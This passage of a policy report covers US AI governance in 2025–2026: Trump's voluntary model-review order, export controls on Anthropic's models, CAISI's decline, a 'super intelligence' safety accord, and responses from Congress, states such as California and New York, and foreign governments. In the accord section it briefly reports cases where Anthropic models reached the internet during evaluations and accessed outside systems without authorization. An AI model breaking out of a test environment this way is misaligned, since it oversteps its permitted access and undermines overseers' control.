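Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called the change "a 180 for the Trump administration" when she spoke to Goldman in early May about the CAISI agreements and the first reports of a coming order. But she worried that evaluations would become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield". After Trump signed the order, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*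 (2026) likewise described "a fundamental shift" from the earlier hands-off approach.

The White House rejected this reading. On the day of the signing, it posted that companies would share "cutting-edge cyber models" voluntarily and that "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". It said such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. Lawyers who advise AI companies mostly agreed that the order was limited. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), of the firm Latham & Watkins, called it "light-touch", and Freshfields noted that it imposed no new duties on developers and did not address civil rights, workers or privacy. Senator Bernie Sanders criticized the order's limits, saying it "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

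Both descriptions are fair. The administration returned to the idea that the government should examine the most powerful models before they spread, which it had shown little interest in when it revoked the Biden order, but it did not go back to requiring information from every developer above a threshold. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubted that the voluntary label would mean much in practice. He called the new order a win for "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" around the military and its contractors, and expected officials to use such open-ended orders to gain control over other aspects of AI, including content.

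### The export controls on Anthropic

The government imposed a legal requirement ten days later. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs a license for a particular product. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had to obtain a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. The law firm called the step unprecedented. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

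Anthropic took the models offline. On June 30 it announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and it restored global access to Fable 5. Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the letter as "effectively creating a licensing regime". R Street argued that it was the mandatory preclearance system the June order had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary framework. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but the letter did not breach the order. Section 3(c) says only that nothing "in this section" authorizes a licensing requirement, and Lutnick acted under export law instead.

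At the administration's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models that month to a few trusted partners, and officials approved access case by case, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the result to Yicai as a system of "soft compliance", in which the program is voluntary in name but a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

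These cases complicate Venkatasubramanian's "live experiment", because a fair test of voluntary governance requires that companies be free to refuse. By mid-June 2026, the government had shown that it might not let them. For two weeks, Anthropic faced tighter federal control than the Biden order had ever imposed, while a developer that had not attracted the White House's attention still had no federal duty to report anything.

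### From the August deadline to December 2026

The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a White House official said on August 3 that it was finished, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The next day, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to review it. 高 reports that they were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. Trump's advisers told them that, for now, the tests would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Biden order's reporting threshold had no such exception. The framework was still not public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

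CAISI was losing staff and visibility at the same time. The administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting head. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

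On September 29, Trump signed an order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order changed terminology, not safety rules. The substance was in a separate two-page accord that he signed the same day with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

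- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord covers some of the same topics as the Biden order's reporting requirement, including biological and chemical threats and the monitoring of models during training. But companies now report to their own boards instead of the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signatories accepted that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense.

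The accord also asks companies to ensure that their models do not break into other systems in unintended ways. By then Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet during evaluations and accessed outside systems without authorization, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. These incidents show that the companies' own controls sometimes failed, but not that the companies had paused safety work, as Venkatasubramanian predicted they would. The public knows about the incidents partly because the companies disclosed them.

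CAISI also took a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On November 8, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that the center still had no permanent director and was not publishing its research. Two former officials said the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let politics affect the center's findings, while others thought it might bring the center more influence and money. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies were following the September accord.

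## How did Congress, the states and foreign governments respond?

Trump could end the reporting duty on his own because Congress had never written it into law. Members of Congress said little about the revocation in early 2025. They said much more later that year, when Trump and his allies tried to stop the states from regulating AI. State legislators and foreign governments changed their approach to AI in 2025, but few gave the revocation as their reason.

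### Republicans in Congress

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025, had already opposed Biden's AI policy in a March 2024 op-ed. He and former senator Phil Gramm wrote that Biden's "aggressive regulation" could cause America to lose its lead in AI, according to the law firm Davis Polk's briefing *Trump administration signals support for domestic AI development*.

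In *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, a July 2024 speech published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz attributed the push for such rules to wealthy AI entrepreneurs. He said they exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud a new bureaucracy that protects them from competition. Cruz called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He did accept that some risks, such as cybersecurity weaknesses, justified narrow laws.

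If Cruz was right, the largest developers had a reason to defend the Biden order when Trump revoked it. They said almost nothing, which is only weak evidence that he was wrong.

Cruz returned to the subject on February 25, 2025, at the confirmation hearing of Michael Kratsios, Trump's nominee to run the White House science office. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *Nomination of Michael Kratsios* (2025), Cruz said the Biden administration had misused a 2020 law to develop standards for evaluating "supposed" risks such as bias and misinformation. He said testing standards "became a Trojan horse for progressive social policies". He also praised the AI plan Trump had ordered on January 23 and warned against Europe's "premature regulations".

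Kratsios did not repeat the charge but said that NIST, which had written the Biden-era guidelines, should concentrate on the science of measurement. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, asked him in writing whether AI systems are biased. He replied that design flaws or unrepresentative training data can make them produce "inconsistent results". He avoided the word "bias", but his answer is close to Doug Calidas's explanation that AI discrimination comes mostly from historical data.

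Cruz's metaphor also exaggerates NIST's power, because its AI guidelines were voluntary. His concern is stronger if courts or federal buyers treat voluntary standards as the expected practice, but he did not give an example.

Republicans were still praising the revocation that September. Opening a hearing with Kratsios, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina called the Biden order a European-style, over-regulatory approach, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*. The comparison is loose, because the European Union's AI Act is a binding law that bans some uses of AI and regulates many others, while the Biden order's only direct requirement for private developers was to provide information.

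Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led a bipartisan House task force on AI, does not appear to have commented on the revocation in January or February. Less than three weeks before the revocation, Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025) called him the "chief artificial intelligence maven on Capitol Hill".

### Democrats in Congress

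The Democrats most active on AI were also quiet. Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Ted Lieu of California and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts do not appear to have issued statements on the revocation in those two months. Trump also pardoned the January 6 rioters and signed immigration orders the day he revoked the order, which may have left little attention for AI.

Some Democrats looked for common ground. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer was trying to revive a bipartisan effort on AI legislation, the Washington Examiner reported on January 30, 2025. Howard Lutnick, asked about the AI Safety Institute during his confirmation hearings for commerce secretary, supported AI standards modeled on the Commerce Department's work in cybersecurity. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, replied, "If you think of it as standards, I think we can get bipartisan agreement." Lutnick later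 kept the institute under a new name.

Rep. Don Beyer argued for mandatory oversight much later, in response to Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary model reviews. In his office's *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump's Latest AI Executive Order*, he said the order "falls short of providing a credible framework" because companies could still release powerful models without meaningful evaluation.

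### Attempts to put the order's policies into law

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the closest attempt to restore the reporting duty. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same general threshold as in the Biden order. The bill would go further than the order by requiring developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and barring them from deploying a model unless they complied.

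The House science committee took up less contentious bills. *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026) lists the ten it considered on June 25, 2026. One, the CREATE AI Act, sponsored by Obernolte and Beyer, would make permanent a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. Biden's order had directed the National Science Foundation to run a pilot of the pool. But members of Congress first introduced the bill in July 2023, three months before Biden signed the order, so the bill was not an effort to rescue the order.

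The committee approved all ten bills. In her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage*, Rep. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she hoped the House would take up the bills before the end of the Congress. She complained that Republicans had rejected or blocked several Democratic priorities, including efforts on young people's exposure to AI.

### Did the states fill the gap?

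Within days of the revocation, lawyers predicted that states would respond. In Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy*, Gerry Stegmaier of the law firm Reed Smith said that state governments were likely to step up regulation and enforcement. The law firm DLA Piper, in its client note *White House AI Executive Order sets its sights on free-market innovation* (2025), expected an "accelerating patchwork" of state laws and lawsuits.

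The patchwork of state AI rules was already growing before the revocation, as DLA Piper's examples show. On January 13, 2025, a week before the revocation, California Attorney General Rob Bonta issued two legal advisories explaining how existing state law applied to AI. The firm wrote that he did so in "apparent anticipation" of Trump's policy, but the statement it quotes from Bonta does not mention Trump. On January 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul told employers to report when AI had played a part in layoffs. A Texas legislator had filed a broad AI bill in December 2024, and Colorado had already passed its law on AI and consumer protection.

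The amount of legislation that followed fits the lawyers' forecast. MeriTalk reported, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, that 38 states adopted more than 100 AI laws in 2025. But AI use was also spreading quickly that year, and the total includes laws on subjects that the Biden order barely touched, so it doesn't show how many of these laws the states would have passed anyway.

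### California's SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, came closest to citing the revocation as a reason for a state law. In a statement included in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for an April 8 hearing, he said California's leadership was "more critical than ever" because the new administration was "shredding the guardrails" on advanced AI. He did not name the Biden order, although it was the most obvious guardrail Trump had removed by then.

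Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan (*CA SB53*, 2025). Trump revoked the Biden order on January 20, so the revocation could not have prompted the bill's introduction. Wiener had also proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, while the Biden order was in force, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

The version of SB 53 that Wiener defended in April protected employees who warned of a "critical risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It covered only developers that had spent at least $100 million on the computing power to train a model, and it did not require them to report on their models. The bill also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster.

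Wiener added the disclosure rules that summer. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) reported in July that the rules would require companies above a compute threshold to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener attributed the bill's recommendations to a group of experts Newsom convened in 2024, not to events in Washington.

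Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Governor's Office called the state a leader in "safe, secure, and trustworthy artificial intelligence", almost the title of Biden's order, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

SB 53 uses the Biden order's general threshold of 10^26 training operations, but its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. (Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a revenue limit, though not for rules on developing models.) These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have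 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

California's rules are better for the public than the revoked federal reporting duty, under which companies' answers were confidential. But they are less useful to a government preparing for a dangerous model, because California does not collect companies' plans for future training runs or the full results of their red-team tests. Its emergency services office is also less able than the federal government to judge a threat from weapons or foreign spies.

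The legislature also softened SB 53 before passing it. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, the final version cut the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million, let companies redact trade secrets from their safety reports, and dropped a requirement to report the theft of code. The Biden order had required companies to describe how they protected their model weights, so SB 53 does not fully fill the gap left by the order's revocation.

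### New York's RAISE Act

Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, had sponsored it. The version the legislature passed in June would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to SB 53.

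Under the amended act, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These duties begin on January 1, 2027. As in California, companies must make most of their required disclosures to the public, and the state gets no advance notice of large training runs.

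### The fight over preemption

Congress divided more openly over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, than it had over the revocation. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from Trump's budget bill a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. In his statement on the signing of SB 53, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Wiener said that his law "builds on this vote for accountability", linking it more directly to the Senate's vote than to the revocation.

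Supporters of preemption tried again at a hearing that September, where Cruz presented a plan for "light-touch" federal regulation and Kratsios called the varying state laws "anti-innovation". Kratsios argued that these laws help the largest companies, which can afford to comply, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz had made the same argument about rules on AI development. The argument is stronger against 50 sets of state rules than it was against a single federal report, but a revenue threshold like California's addresses much of it. Cruz did not say what a federal standard replacing the state laws would contain.

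In December, Republican leaders failed to get a pause on state AI laws into the annual defense bill. Trump then signed an order against such laws on December 11. Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* explains that he set up a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court, rather than trying to ban them outright. He also threatened to withhold some rural broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration disliked. He asked his advisers to propose a national framework to Congress, but told them not to recommend preempting state laws on child safety and some other subjects.

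In the same order, Trump directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI as a way to displace state rules. He had ended another federal reporting duty less than a year earlier.

Democrats who had been quiet in January now responded immediately. Senator Edward Markey said Trump was "delivering exactly what his billionaire benefactors demanded" (Office of Senator Edward Markey, *Senator Markey Statement on Trump AI Regulation Moratorium Executive Order*, 2025). Representative Don Beyer argued that states were "wisely taking the lead" because Congress had been slow (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump's AI Order*, 2025). Representative Ted Lieu objected on legal grounds that an executive order "cannot create law and cannot preempt state authority" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Rep Lieu Statement on Trump's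 Executive Order Restricting State Regulation of AI*, 2025).

Lieu's principle is sound. A president needs Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling to override a state statute. The threat to broadband money may have discouraged some legislators even without a court ruling.

Some Republicans also objected. In a statement, House Science Committee Democrats cited Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who said that Trump's order "can't preempt state legislative action". They also cited a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general who had written to congressional leaders in November to oppose preemption. Cruz supported Trump's order and said that those who disagreed "would cede ground to China".

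Congress took up the dispute again in 2026. At a House hearing in January, Kratsios avoided details of the framework he was supposed to draft, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). The White House later proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override most state laws, MeriTalk reported. Beyer, Lieu and three other House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to repeal the December order, with 29 more Democrats as cosponsors, and Schatz planned a Senate version.

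In February 2026, Wiener told a conference in Washington that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Adopting it nationally would give companies the single set of rules they had asked for, but would also bring back mandatory federal disclosure. SB 53 and the RAISE Act remained law because Trump's order had not repealed any state statutes.

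### Foreign governments

Direct official comment on the revocation is scarce, and the European Commission does not appear to have issued any. News reports placed remarks that Clara Chappaz, France's AI minister, made at Davos on January 22, 2025, beside the revocation. But PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* shows that she was discussing the EU's own AI Act, which she wanted companies to see as a "tool to help you go faster". China announced an AI investment fund on January 19, the day before the revocation. Observers saw the fund as a response to American restrictions on chip exports, according to *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025), a commentary from Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute.

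The commentary, published on February 7, argued that America's retreat would leave a vacuum in global AI safety that Britain and the EU could fill. Britain had hosted the first international AI safety summit, in 2023, and founded the first national safety institute.

At the Paris AI summit on February 11, Vice President JD Vance urged European governments to regulate less. Britain moved closer to Washington by joining the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The British government said it refused because the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

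Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would focus on extreme risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and no longer on bias or free speech. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle called AI something "we need to supercharge, not suppress", according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance's Push for Tech Dominance* (2025). Bloomberg Law presented the change as an effort to align with the United States, though Lutnick did not remove "safety" from the American institute's name until June.

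The best evidence of American influence is Britain's delay of a planned AI bill. The bill was expected to make companies submit their most powerful models to the institute for testing, a stronger requirement than the Biden order's. In late February 2025, Labour sources told The Guardian that the government had delayed it, partly to align with the Trump administration. The sources were anonymous, but they belonged to the governing party and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing motive. They blamed Trump's general hostility to regulation, not the revocation specifically.

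A day after Vance's speech, the European Commission published a work program that withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for consumers to sue over harm caused by AI. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, told the Financial Times that the aim was to cut bureaucracy and make Europe more competitive, and denied that American pressure had played a part, according to *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence* (Gülen, 2025).

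An official in her position would probably deny it, but her explanation is plausible. In 2024, before Trump's election, former European Central Bank head Mario Draghi published a harsh report on Europe's ability to attract investment. One day was also too short for the Commission to rewrite its annual program in response to a speech, although officials already knew Trump's views.

The withdrawal did not affect the EU's AI Act, which applies to American companies operating there. Aaron Tantleff, a technology lawyer at Foley & Lardner, told Roll Call soon after the revocation that multinational clients were saying, "I can't not comply with EU laws." He worried that following Europe's rules against bias might put them in conflict with Trump's new policies.
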